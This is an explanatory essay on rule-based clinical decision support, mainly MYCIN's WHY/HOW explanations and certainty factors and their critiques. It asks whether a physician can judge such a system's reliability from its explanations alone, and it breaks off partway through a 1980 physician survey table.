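# Can clinicians judge a rule-based system's reliability from its explanations?

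## Rule-based decision support and what its reliability means

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient when they have a decision to make. It may warn a physician that the patient is allergic to the drug just ordered, or remind a surgical team to order protection against blood clots after a joint replacement. Both examples come from PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, last reviewed in 2025. By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic health records with some form of decision support.

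Much decision-support software works from if-then rules that people wrote, and some of it can show a physician which rules produced a piece of advice. A physician may see such an explanation without any record of how often the program has been right. People disagree about whether the explanation alone can show how reliable the program is.

### How a rule-based system reaches its advice

According to *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US government's office for health information technology (ONC), decision support needs medical knowledge in a form that computers can use, facts about the individual patient, and a system that combines them. In a rule-based system, the medical knowledge is written as rules. Each rule has an if-part, which lists conditions, and a then-part, which gives a conclusion or an action. An example is "If the patient has a recorded penicillin allergy and the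 order is for penicillin, then display a warning."

The knowledge base is the stored set of rules and general facts. A separate program, the rule interpreter, compares the rules with the facts of a case and draws conclusions. It is also called an "inference engine" or, in newer papers such as Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, a "rule engine". Because the knowledge base and the interpreter are separate, an expert can correct one rule without anyone having to rewrite the program.

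The allergy warning needs only one rule. Advice on a diagnosis or a treatment usually needs a chain of rules, in which the conclusion of one rule satisfies a condition of another. An interpreter can work through the chain from either end. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts and applies the rules whose conditions they satisfy. In backward chaining, it starts from a goal, finds the rules that could achieve it, and looks for the facts those rules need.

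Two rules from MYCIN, a program of the 1970s that advised physicians on antimicrobial drugs, are enough to show backward chaining at work. Rule 36 appears in van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, and Rule 60 in Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*. In plain words:

- Rule 36: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is bacteroides.
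- Rule 60: if the organism is bacteroides, then choose a drug from a list of five, headed by clindamycin and chloramphenicol.

When the goal is to choose a drug, the interpreter searches for rules whose then-part names drugs and finds Rule 60. That rule applies only if the organism is bacteroides, which has not yet been established, so the identity of the organism becomes a subgoal. The interpreter then searches for rules that conclude something about identity and finds Rule 36, which needs the stain, the shape and the response to oxygen. No rule supplies these facts, so the program prompts the physician for them. If the answers are gram-negative, rod and anaerobic, Rule 36 succeeds, bacteroides becomes a likely identity, and Rule 60 produces its list of drugs. If the physician does not know an answer, the interpreter ignores the rule and tries others.

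The example omits many other rules about an organism's identity, as well as rules that narrowed the list of drugs. One of these excluded clindamycin, the first drug on Rule 60's list, whenever the patient had meningitis. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses the strength of the evidence, not the share of past cases in which Rule 36 was right.

Forward chaining through the same two rules would give the same drugs, but backward chaining changes the dialogue. Each question appears on the screen because some rule requires the answer. This made it easy for MYCIN's designers to let a physician type WHY to see that rule, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion.

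### MYCIN

MYCIN grew out of discussions between medical and computer science researchers at Stanford University in spring 1972, as Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe recount in the *Preface* to their 1984 book on the project. Its name is the ending that many antimicrobial drugs share. Shortliffe, who joined the project as a medical student, described the first version in his 1974 dissertation. The program had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

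The designers wanted a program that could stand in for an infectious-disease specialist when none was available. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the book, explains the need. A laboratory usually takes 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism with certainty. A very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the physician has to choose a drug on partial evidence. In a 1972 study of one community hospital, expert physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 patients who were receiving antimicrobials. They judged 13% of the decisions rational, 66% clearly irrational, and the rest questionable.

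A consultation ran as a typed dialogue. In the sample that van Melle prints, the patient is a 55-year-old man with a gram-negative rod in his blood. After many questions about the culture and the patient, the program lists four likely organisms and recommends gentamicin, at a dose based on his weight, because it covers all four.

MYCIN's advice did well in tests, but the system never went into routine clinical use. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, Buchanan and Shortliffe attribute this mostly to practical obstacles. A physician would have had to find a free terminal, retype laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, and sit through a session that could take 30 minutes or even an hour. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team also intended to test the program on the hospital wards but never did. MYCIN's explanations can therefore be compared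 only with its test results, not with its performance in real use.

### Rules in hospitals today

Long after MYCIN, most decision support still consists of rule-based expert systems that display alerts, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (Janumpally, Nanua and colleagues, 2025). Hospitals now use machine learning alongside these systems. ONC found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. But research on clinicians' acceptance of decision support still focuses more on older types of system. Among the studies in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (2025), 45 evaluated systems built on guidelines, rules or algorithms, and 13 evaluated those built on AI or machine learning.

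Today's rules are often much simpler than MYCIN's. In *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support*, Weyant, Zelyas and colleagues (2026) studied alerts used in Alberta, Canada. These appear when a clinician orders a blood test for an infection and the patient's record already contains the answer. For example, if the patient has tested positive for measles antibodies before, another test will add nothing. The alert gives the reason and the date of the earlier result. Over one year and about 1.7 million orders, the rules produced 23,053 alerts, and clinicians did not go ahead with the test in 99.4% of those cases.

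The 99.4% figure counts what clinicians did after the alert appeared and does not measure how good the rules are. A clinician can accept a mistaken alert as easily as a sound one, and Weyant and colleagues cannot rule out that some clinicians accepted the alerts without reviewing them.

*Dampening and Amplifying Clinical Uncertainty* (Yogev, Parag and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert platform in a children's cancer unit in Israel. The platform uses no machine learning and runs on 110 rules that the unit's own nurses specified. One rule uses a red margin to flag any child who has neutropenia (a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection) and at least one abnormal vital sign. In its first 62 working days, the platform caught 61 safety events that the hospital's safety team confirmed. That is a good sign, but the unit did not record how many alerts fired or how many the staff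 overrode, so nobody can work out what share of the alerts deserved attention. The nurses can therefore know exactly what a red margin means without having a figure for how often it is right.

### Correctness, reliability and scope

A physician who reads a recommendation may want to know three things: whether it is right for this patient (correctness), how often the system is right across the cases in which people use it (reliability), and which patients and setting the system was built for (scope). People use the word "trust" for all three, but the answer to one doesn't settle the others.

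*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports that 82% of the *E. coli* isolated at Stanford Hospital at the time were sensitive to gentamicin in laboratory tests. A hypothetical program has a single rule: if the organism is *E. coli*, give gentamicin. If its advice counts as right whenever the drug works against the patient's strain in the laboratory, the program would be right for about 82 of 100 such patients at Stanford. It would be wrong for a patient with a resistant strain, even though it is right about four times in five overall.

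If the rule instead recommended a drug that works against only 10% of strains, the program would be wrong nine times in ten, but a patient who happened to carry a sensitive strain would still get the right drug.

The physician treating either patient can learn whether the recommendation was correct within a day or two, when the laboratory's sensitivity results come back. Measuring reliability requires results from many patients. The reasoning shown is the same for all 100 patients (the organism is *E. coli*, therefore gentamicin), so the physician cannot use it to tell the 82 successes from the 18 failures. Whether 82% is reliable enough depends on how ill the patients are and what else the physician could give them.

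Whether advice is right depends on the standard used, such as laboratory sensitivity or the opinion of a panel of experts, and these standards may disagree. It also depends on which part of the advice is being judged. In van Melle's sample consultation, gentamicin covers four organisms, so the drug could be the right choice even if the organism at the top of the list was the wrong one.

Reliability depends on scope because a figure like 82% applies to one hospital at one time. The one-rule program will do worse at a hospital with more resistant strains, even with its rule unchanged. MYCIN at first did not consider infections caused by viruses or fungi, and it could only ever choose among the 120 organisms on its list. Its scope was also limited in time, because active work on the program stopped in late 1978. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* records that within five years a new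 generation of antibiotics had changed the best choice for a number of common infections.

Modern rules also depend on place and patient. Yogev and colleagues note that rules written for one hospital often fail in another because information systems, coding and protocols differ. The Alberta rules include exceptions for particular groups. Repeating a hepatitis B antibody test is normally pointless after a positive result, but immunity can fade, and a patient who has been sexually assaulted may need protective treatment regardless of the earlier result. The rule therefore allows a repeat test after a sexual assault. Without this exception, the rule's overall accuracy would hardly change, but it would be wrong for a small group of patients to whom the answer matters a great deal.

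### The question and three answers to it

The question is whether a physician can tell how often a rule-based system will be right for the patients it is used for, given an explanation of how it reached its advice but no accuracy figure or track record for the system.

One view is that a physician who has followed the system's reasoning on several cases and found it reasonable has grounds to trust it on new ones. Buchanan and Shortliffe come close to stating this view in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. A second view, which grew out of the work of William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, is that the displayed rules leave out the medical reasons for believing them, so a physician can follow each step and still be unable to check it. A third is that reliability is a matter of results, so it can be established only by counting the system's successes and failures on cases with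 known answers, however sensible its explanations look.

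## What an explanation from a rule-based system tells a physician

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe wanted to see which rule had led MYCIN to ask the question on the screen, so he added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. The team then saw that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis, who had joined the project by then, replaced RULE with WHY and added HOW, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*.

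### From a question to its source

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print part of a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY instead of answering.

MYCIN first restates the request in full to show the physician how it was interpreted. It then prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism (the bacterial family it belongs to). Rule 037 follows, with its conditions in two parts. The conditions already established are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (it grows with or without oxygen). The one still open is that the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital. If that holds, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", of strength 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family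 of *E. coli*. The program also prints the rule's weak evidence, of strength 0.1, that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The physician now knows what the answer will do. A "no" completes Rule 037, and a "yes" makes it fail.

If the physician asks WHY a second time, MYCIN moves up one level and explains why it needs the category. It prints the higher goal, which is to identify the organism, along with Rule 003. The program has already established that the culture came from a normally sterile site. If the organism also matches at least one member of its family in its response to oxygen and its growth pattern, there is strong evidence (0.9) for each matching member as the organism's identity.

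The program numbers every condition it prints, so the physician can ask where any of them came from. If the physician enters HOW 1.3 to ask about "facultative", the program shows that it inferred this from rule 027. The rule gave evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism is facultative and 0.2 that it is anaerobic, and the program used the stronger of the two. If the physician enters HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question (11) where the physician entered it.

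According to Shortliffe, a physician who entered the wrong stain can reopen that question with the command CHANGE 11. Disputing "facultative" takes more work, because the physician has to look up Rule 027 and judge its conditions as well.

A longer exchange in van Melle shows why it is useful to ask HOW. MYCIN asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase (an enzyme that breaks down penicillin) to a blood culture. The physician asks WHY three times and learns that the answer helps determine whether the organism is a contaminant, which bears on whether it is causing significant disease and therefore whether it requires therapy. One condition for concluding that it requires therapy is that the identity of the organism "is known". When the physician asks HOW, MYCIN replies that the physician had been unsure of the identity when asked, and that a single rule had then concluded group A streptococcus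 with a strength of 0.29. MYCIN treats an identity as known if the best candidate has a certainty factor above 0.2. A physician who read only the WHY answer would probably have taken "known" to mean something much more certain.

### The history tree

The program can answer these questions because it keeps a record of the consultation as it goes, called the history tree. Each node of the tree is a goal. The node holds the question that the program asked to reach the goal, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded or failed and why. The node for a subgoal hangs below the node that contains the rule that needed it. In outline, the part of the tree behind the exchange about the hospital looks like this:

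- Identity of the organism: question 7 asked; Rule 009 failed, Rule 003 succeeded
  - Gram stain: question 11 asked; no rules
  - Category: Rule 037 succeeded
    - Hospital-acquired: question 15 asked; no rules

A rule trace records which rules the program tried in one case, which succeeded and which facts they used. To answer a WHY question, the program starts at the current goal and reads up the trace. For example, "hospital-acquired" is under "category" because Rule 037 connects them. To answer a HOW question, the program reads down the trace.

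After MYCIN gives its advice, the physician can question it in ordinary English. The program recognises questions by comparing them with about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. Scott and colleagues list five types of question about a consultation: what the value of a fact is, how the program established it, how the program used it, why the program never asked about it, and what a particular rule contributed.

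A physician can also ask why the program did *not* reach a conclusion, for example why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program searches for every rule that could have concluded streptococcus, finds only Rule 033, and checks the history tree to see why that rule wasn't applied. The program never tried Rule 033 because the rule requires a coccus (a round organism) and this organism is a rod. If the physician asks why the organism can't be a coccus, the program answers that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

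Some of these answers are very detailed. When asked how it used one organism's response to oxygen, the program lists three rules that used the fact, five that failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but had not succeeded. When asked why it skipped Rule 112, it prints a loop in which finding the organism's identity required a chain of other facts, the last of which required the identity.

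The physician can also query the knowledge base with general questions, such as how to treat meningococcal bacteremia (a bloodstream infection). MYCIN returns a ranked list of drugs, from penicillin at 0.91 down to tetracycline at 0.4. These figures express the drugs' relative efficacy. They are not success rates and don't measure how often the program is right.

### What a physician can check

A physician can use these answers to check the facts about the patient, including the question at which someone entered each one. The physician can also check the content of every rule, for example by asking whether an infection caught outside hospital really points towards the Enterobacteriaceae, and can follow the links between goals to see why the program sought a fact. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) wrote in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that an expert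 who checks the reasoning in this way may find rules that need refining or adding.

MYCIN's answers never include how often Rule 037 has been right, how many patients it has applied to, or how often MYCIN's recommendations have turned out well. They also leave out the medical reasons for believing the rules. Scott and colleagues list nine kinds of explanation that a consultation program should be able to give, including how it made a decision, why it did not use a piece of information and what it is currently doing. None of the nine concerns results in earlier cases. MYCIN could not have reported those results anyway, because its history tree covers one consultation and its permanent store holds rules and medical facts, with no record of what happened to past patients.

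The program does print the rule it used. Van Melle explains that the body of each rule is LISP code that the computer executes, and that the program produces the English version from that same code. Each function in the language has a phrase with blanks that the program fills in. Nobody writes the explanation separately, so it cannot fall out of date when someone edits the rule. Rule 037 changed over the years, and a physician who typed WHY saw whichever version was running. The version in Shortliffe's account has no condition about hospitals and requires an aerobic organism.

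This faithfulness has limits. The English omits some of what the code does. For example, the program treats "the morphology of the organism is rod" as satisfied whenever the evidence for a rod exceeds 0.2, a threshold the sentence doesn't mention. The account of why a rule failed is also less direct than the printed rule. Scott and colleagues wrote a separate routine for each type of question, using their own knowledge of the rule interpreter, rather than having the program read the interpreter's code. These answers are therefore right only as long as the routines match the interpreter.

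The physician and the expert who wrote the rules may also understand a word differently. For example, MYCIN asks whether an earlier dose of a drug was "adequate". The rules assume that both people mean the same thing by this, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the chapter on how MYCIN handled doubtful evidence, concedes that the system could not guarantee it. If they meant different things, the trace would accurately report reasoning based on a misunderstanding.

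### Certainty factors

A physician deciding how far to trust the program will look at the certainty factors in its answers. These range from −1, which means that the program treats the hypothesis as disproved, to 1, which means that it treats the hypothesis as known to be true. A value of 0 means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against the hypothesis balances out.

Each rule and each fact in a consultation carries a number. For a rule, an expert supplied the number to show how strong the conclusion is when the conditions are certain. Physicians could attach their own number to an answer by entering a whole number between −10 and 10, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe notes that using whole numbers also discouraged people from comparing them with probabilities. In the English text, 0.8 and above becomes "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.4 up to 0.8 "suggestive",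 and anything lower "weakly suggestive".

The formal definition does start from probability. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a paper from 1976, gives it in a form that can be rearranged as follows. Let P(h) be the probability of a hypothesis before some piece of evidence comes in, and P(h|e) the probability afterwards. If the evidence favours the hypothesis, the certainty factor is

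(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)).

When evidence supports a hypothesis, the certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 20% to 80%, the doubt falls from 80 points to 20. That removes 60 of the 80 points, so the certainty factor is 0.75. When evidence counts against a hypothesis, the certainty factor is the share of the existing probability that the evidence removes, with a minus sign.

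When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths x and y, MYCIN combines them as x + y(1 − x). Suppose the strengths are 0.4 and 0.2. The first rule removes 0.4 of the doubt, leaving 0.6. The second removes 0.2 of that 0.6, or 0.12, so the combined strength is 0.52. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can approach 1 but never pass it.

One of the printed answers shows such a total building up after a physician asks how MYCIN knows that an organism is *E. coli*. It lists the physician's own earlier reply, *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and then the running total after each of three rules: 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The final total includes the physician's own estimate, without which the three rules would have reached only about 0.63 by the same formula.

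The designers had more difficulty with conflicting evidence. At first MYCIN added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis and subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might reach 0.999, and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just under the 0.2 that a hypothesis needed to count. This occasionally led to wrong conclusions. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, so the same rules applied to the same patient gave about 0.99.

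Uncertainty also passes along a chain of rules. MYCIN multiplies the certainty of a rule's weakest condition by the strength of the rule. If a rule of strength 0.9 depends on a condition with a certainty of 0.8, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a rule of strength 0.8 has conditions with certainties of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, MYCIN uses only the 0.6, and the conclusion has a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

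In the exchange about the hospital, the WHY answer shows 0.8 beside the Enterobacteriaceae, which is the strength of Rule 037 when all its conditions are certain. But one of the conditions, "facultative", has a certainty of only 0.8. Even if the physician answers "no" and everything else is certain, the rule will support the family at only 0.64, which is "suggestive" rather than "strongly suggestive" on MYCIN's scale. To find this out, the physician has to ask HOW and multiply the two values.

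### Why 0.8 does not mean right 80% of the time

A few of MYCIN's certainty factors came from data. For example, the rules that relate the cause of meningitis to the patient's age used published studies of how common each cause is. Most of the factors were experts' judgements, and according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, most of these judgements combined probability with the benefits and drawbacks of acting. The chapter's example is a rule that suggests treating burn patients for *Pseudomonas*. Other organisms can also infect burns, but *Pseudomonas* got extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A physician who sees a high number on such a rule can't tell from the explanation whether it reflects how likely the organism is or how dangerous it would be to miss.

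A certainty factor could also reflect the expert's doubt about the rule itself. A value of 0.2 might mean that the conclusion becomes 20% more probable, or that the expert was only 20% sure there was a connection. The values clustered around 0.8 and 0.2. The chapter suggests that experts liked 0.8 for strong associations because it seemed less binding than 0.9.

Messages that the team exchanged in February 1976 show how Victor Yu chose the certainty factors for the meningitis rules. He adjusted various factors until he found a scale that worked with the program's formulas and its 0.2 cut-off, then assigned numbers from that scale and did not adjust them further. Janice Aikins worried that experts on the East Coast would disagree with the values that Stanford's experts chose. Yu replied that this was an advantage, because if another physician had data against a number, the team should know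 about it. That was a reasonable reply, but a number that experts at two hospitals might set differently is not a measured success rate.

MYCIN's output also shows that certainty factors cannot be read as probabilities. In one consultation, the program lists eight possible identities for a single organism: *E. coli* (0.74), bacteroides (0.7), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.4) and five others with lower values. Only one can be correct, so their probabilities could not add up to more than 1, but these certainty factors add up to 2.51. In theory, the model also prohibited a total above 1, but Shortliffe admitted in an internal memo that the rules often broke this limit.

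MYCIN's certainty factors apply to intermediate conclusions, such as the identity of an organism, but its advice is a drug. As with gentamicin, the drug can be right even if the organism was misidentified, and a correct identification can still lead to the wrong drug. This is a further reason to think that Darlington's *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (2008) overstates what certainty factors offered when it says they gave MYCIN's users an understanding of the likelihood of the advice.

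### How much the exact numbers mattered

If the numbers were rough judgements, a physician might reasonably worry that slightly different ones would have produced different advice. In 1979 William Clancey and Gregory Cooper tested this by rerunning the ten cases from the team's formal evaluation of the meningitis rules, with every rule's certainty factor rounded to a coarser scale. A five-step scale, for example, left only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 as positive values, and a two-step scale left only 0.5 and 1.

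| Steps between 0 and 1 | Same organisms, same therapy | Different organisms, same therapy | Different organisms, different therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The recommended therapy hardly changed until the certainty factor scale was reduced to very few steps. Even with two steps, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that MYCIN's chains of inference were short, that a single rule often settled a conclusion, and that one drug usually covers many organisms, so the list of suspected organisms can change without changing the prescription. This partly answers Yu, who had insisted in 1976 that the meningitis rules were sensitive to their certainty factors, since changing the scale somewhat affected the list of organisms but mostly left the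 treatment the same.

Clancey and Cooper's test is reassuring about small errors in MYCIN's numbers. Rounding to five steps moves a value by 0.1 at most, so the test could not show what happens when an expert gives 0.8 to a rule that deserves 0.1. They also compared MYCIN's advice only with its own advice before the rounding, so their table shows how often the advice stayed the same, not how often it was right.

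If rounding a 0.7 up to 0.8 doesn't change the treatment, then a physician who sees 0.8 on the screen instead of 0.7 learns very little about whether the treatment is right.

### What Adams and Heckerman found wrong with the arithmetic

Adams showed that a large part of the scheme follows from ordinary probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent, but this condition is restrictive. For example, if a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1 in 11 and one piece of evidence has a strength of 0.7, a second independent piece can have a strength of only about 0.04, because a higher value would push the probability above 1. An expert who assigns a strength to each rule separately has no way to respect a limit that depends on the other rules.

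Adams also found that certainty factors can put hypotheses in the wrong order. If the same evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%, the first gets a certainty factor of 0.5 and the second gets 0.75, even though the first is still more probable. A physician who read the list from the top would start with the less likely hypothesis. Adams thought that MYCIN had succeeded anyway because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and doubted that the model would do as well in many other fields. The MYCIN team largely agreed, writing that there would have been reason to doubt the model if the program had needed to pick a single best diagnosis instead of treating for a group of leading candidates.

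David Heckerman, a computer scientist and pathologist, took the criticism further in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* (1985), which showed that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them. He proposed keeping the formulas and changing the definition. In his later article *The Certainty-Factor Model*, the certainty factor depends on the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a ratio λ of 1 or more, the certainty factor is (λ − 1)/λ. A value of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 5, so the evidence multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by five.

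The two definitions give very different meanings to the same 0.8:

| Probability before the evidence | After it, by the original definition | After it, by Heckerman's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 10% | 82% | 36% |
| 50% | 90% | 83% |

Under the original definition, a certainty factor is close to the probability that the conclusion is true when the hypothesis starts out improbable, which helps to explain why people confused the two. Under Heckerman's definition, a conclusion marked 0.8 can still be very unlikely. Both definitions measure a change in belief, so the physician also needs to know how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence, and MYCIN's explanations do not include that.

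Heckerman also objected that the model applies each rule independently of the others. If radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths after the Chernobyl accident, belief in the deaths should rise a lot if the reports are independent, but much less if all three took the story from one source. The certainty-factor formula treats both cases the same, so in the second it counts the same evidence three times. A medical program would make the same mistake when several rules rely on what is really one finding.

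Another of his examples concerns a burglar alarm that an earthquake can set off. The rules "if the alarm sounds, then there has been a burglary" and "if there has been an earthquake, then the alarm sounds" are both sensible. But if the radio reports an earthquake, the program assigns more certainty to the alarm having sounded and then, by the first rule, to a burglary. A person would think a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Someone who checked the trace one rule at a time could approve every line and still accept the wrong conclusion.

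Clancey had run into the problem while working on the project. In a memo of March 1976, he wrote three rules for predicting rain, one each for the forecast, the season and the clouds, and gave them strengths he believed were valid. For a cloudy summer day with a slight chance of rain in the forecast, the rules combined to give −0.71, close to certainty that it would stay dry. His own estimate was 0.5 in favour of rain.

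Shortliffe came to share much of this view. He had outlined five alternative models in January 1976, but the team implemented none of them, mainly because the program's decisions were already good and partly for lack of time. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, which are based on probability theory and explicitly represent the dependencies between pieces of evidence.

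### What an alert displays today

Few later systems tried to explain as much as MYCIN did. Darlington found in 2008 that the healthcare literature had contained little on explanation since the mid-1980s. Today's alerts are also simpler, so there is less to explain.

The Alberta alert against repeat blood tests shows its conclusion, the gist of the rule behind it and the date of the earlier result that triggered it. In MYCIN's terms, this is a HOW answer given without a request. The clinician can quickly look up the earlier result and confirm it. The clinician has no second WHY to ask, because a single rule connects the record to the advice. A penicillin warning has the same structure.

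Other displays give less information. The red margin in the Israeli children's cancer unit shows only that a rule has fired, so a nurse who doesn't already know the rule would have to find out what the red means.

An alert of this kind usually needs no certainty factor, since its conditions are either in the record or not, and this removes one source of confusion. However, a reason and a date do not show how often such alerts are right. A physician could ask MYCIN why it had not concluded streptococcus, but when no alert appears, the physician has nothing on the screen to question.

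## The case that physicians can judge a system by its explanations

The demand for medical programs to explain their reasoning predates MYCIN's WHY command. In *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making*, Gorry (1973) looked back on a program that his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written to advise on acute kidney failure. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the program made good decisions, but Gorry thought its method, decision analysis, suited only small, well-defined choices between actions. He had more hope for a new program that reasoned with experts' knowledge, and explanation was one of three problems he wanted to work on to make it useful. For experts to use and improve such a program directly, it would have to show them the steps of each deduction and the facts behind it, so that an expert could "correct one or more of them if necessary".

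Gorry was thinking of experts who would repair the program as they used it. Shortliffe and his colleagues read the paper while they were building MYCIN and wanted the same openness for the physicians who would take its advice. Explanations did help with repairs. Clancey (2019) recalled in a conference talk that the team used MYCIN's explanations every day to refine its medical models. But an expert who fixes a bad rule improves the program without learning how often it is right, before or after the repair.

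### What MYCIN's designers claimed

Looking back in 1984, Buchanan and Shortliffe gave five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Only acceptance bears on reliability. They wrote that if users understand how a system reaches its conclusions on several test cases and find the process reasonable, "they will be more likely to trust its conclusions on new cases". They added that users should see the system respond to differences between cases. A program that recommended gentamicin for every patient could print a plausible reason each time, and a physician who saw only similar patients would not notice that the recommendation never changed.

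As worded, this claim is only that users will trust the program more if they find its reasoning reasonable. A physician who wants to know how reliable the program is also needs to know whether that extra trust is deserved. Buchanan and Shortliffe don't argue separately that it is. They seem to assume reasoning that looks reasonable to physicians on test cases is a fair guide to other cases.

Physicians answer morally and legally for what they do to patients, so Buchanan and Shortliffe think they must understand why a recommendation is appropriate before they act on it. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm calls the modern version of this position the Explanation View. On this view, clinicians must have access to an explanation of why a system produced its output. Physicians' responsibility is a good reason to give them explanations, but it doesn't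 show that physicians who have explanations can tell good advice from bad.

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) comes closer to saying how an explanation could reveal unreliability. Expert programs use rules of thumb that work in most cases but can fail in unusual ones, so a user who doubts a program's advice should be able to ask what method it used and why. An explanation can also help the user notice when a case lies outside the program's expertise.

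Swartout's own program, XPLAIN, shows how a physician might judge a system by its explanations. XPLAIN generated a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Several conditions make a patient more sensitive to the drug, including low potassium, high calcium, damage to the heart muscle and a recent heart attack. At that stage, XPLAIN covered only the first three. A physician whose patient had just had a heart attack could notice that the reasons for the dose didn't mention it and conclude, without needing an accuracy figure, that the program had not allowed for it.

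### The argument in four premises

Put together, these claims make an argument with four premises:

1. **Faithfulness.** The explanation reports the rules and facts that the program actually used.
2. **Knowledge.** The physician knows enough medicine to judge those rules and facts.
3. **Fault-finding.** If the advice is wrong, the physician can find the step where it went wrong.
4. **Carry-over.** If the reasoning is sound in the cases the physician has checked, it will generally be sound in others.

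If faithfulness, knowledge and fault-finding all hold, a physician who reads an explanation and finds no fault can conclude that the recommendation is correct for that patient. Judging the system also requires carry-over. Without it, a physician could check a hundred recommendations perfectly and still have no reason to expect the next one to be correct.

The explanations that rule-based systems give are generally faithful, meaning they describe the reasoning the system actually used. A MYCIN trace, for example, showed a physician how the program reached its conclusion, apart from gaps such as the hidden 0.2 threshold.

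The knowledge premise also has some support. Scott and colleagues point out that a consultation program need not imitate how a human thinks, as long as it uses the same or similar knowledge to reach the same or similar answers. MYCIN's rules therefore contain terms that any physician learned in medical school. But MYCIN was meant for physicians who had no infectious-disease specialist to call. In one hospital, reviewers found only 13% of antimicrobial decisions rational, and the physicians they reviewed were the kind who would have to judge MYCIN's rules. A defender can reply that it is easier to recognise a good reason than to think of one, just as a student can follow a proof he could not have found. That seems right for many rules, but less so for a rule whose content is new to the reader.

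Explanations can help physicians find errors in how a program reached its result. In spring 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run an earlier digitalis program and ask their questions aloud as they went. One asked how the program had calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, because the figure was "a little lower than I anticipated". The program could print each step of its method. For example, it set a reduction factor of 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously. A physician who knew that the calcium reading was a laboratory mistake could identify that step and disregard the reduction.

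The user in this example started with an expectation of what the dose should be. A physician without one has to judge each line on its own, without knowing which to suspect.

Carry-over is the most ambitious premise, but critics usually underestimate how well a rule-based system supports it. The program uses the same stored rules for every patient. A physician who finds Rule 037 medically correct on Monday can expect MYCIN to apply it with the same strength on Friday, unless someone has edited it. A human consultant might be tired on Friday or overreact to a recent bad case. Checking a rule once is therefore more useful than checking one opinion from a colleague, and a physician will read a growing share of the knowledge base while working through cases.

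Swartout's remark about rules of thumb weakens this argument. If such rules work in most cases and fail in unusual ones, the first several cases a physician checks will probably be ordinary ones, where the rules seem most reliable. The physician also sees only the rules that the system used in those cases.

### What physicians asked for in 1980

The MYCIN group had evidence that physicians wanted explanations. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey first published in 1981, collected answers from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing in August 1980. The other 61 were the 41% who replied out of a random sample of Stanford's medical faculty and affiliated local physicians. (*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* puts the number at 200, but the survey's own report gives 146.)

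The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do. The scale ran from −2 for a capability they thought unimportant to +2 for one they thought important. These are some of the average ratings:

| A consultation program should ... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and flexible enough to use at any time and place | 1.14 |
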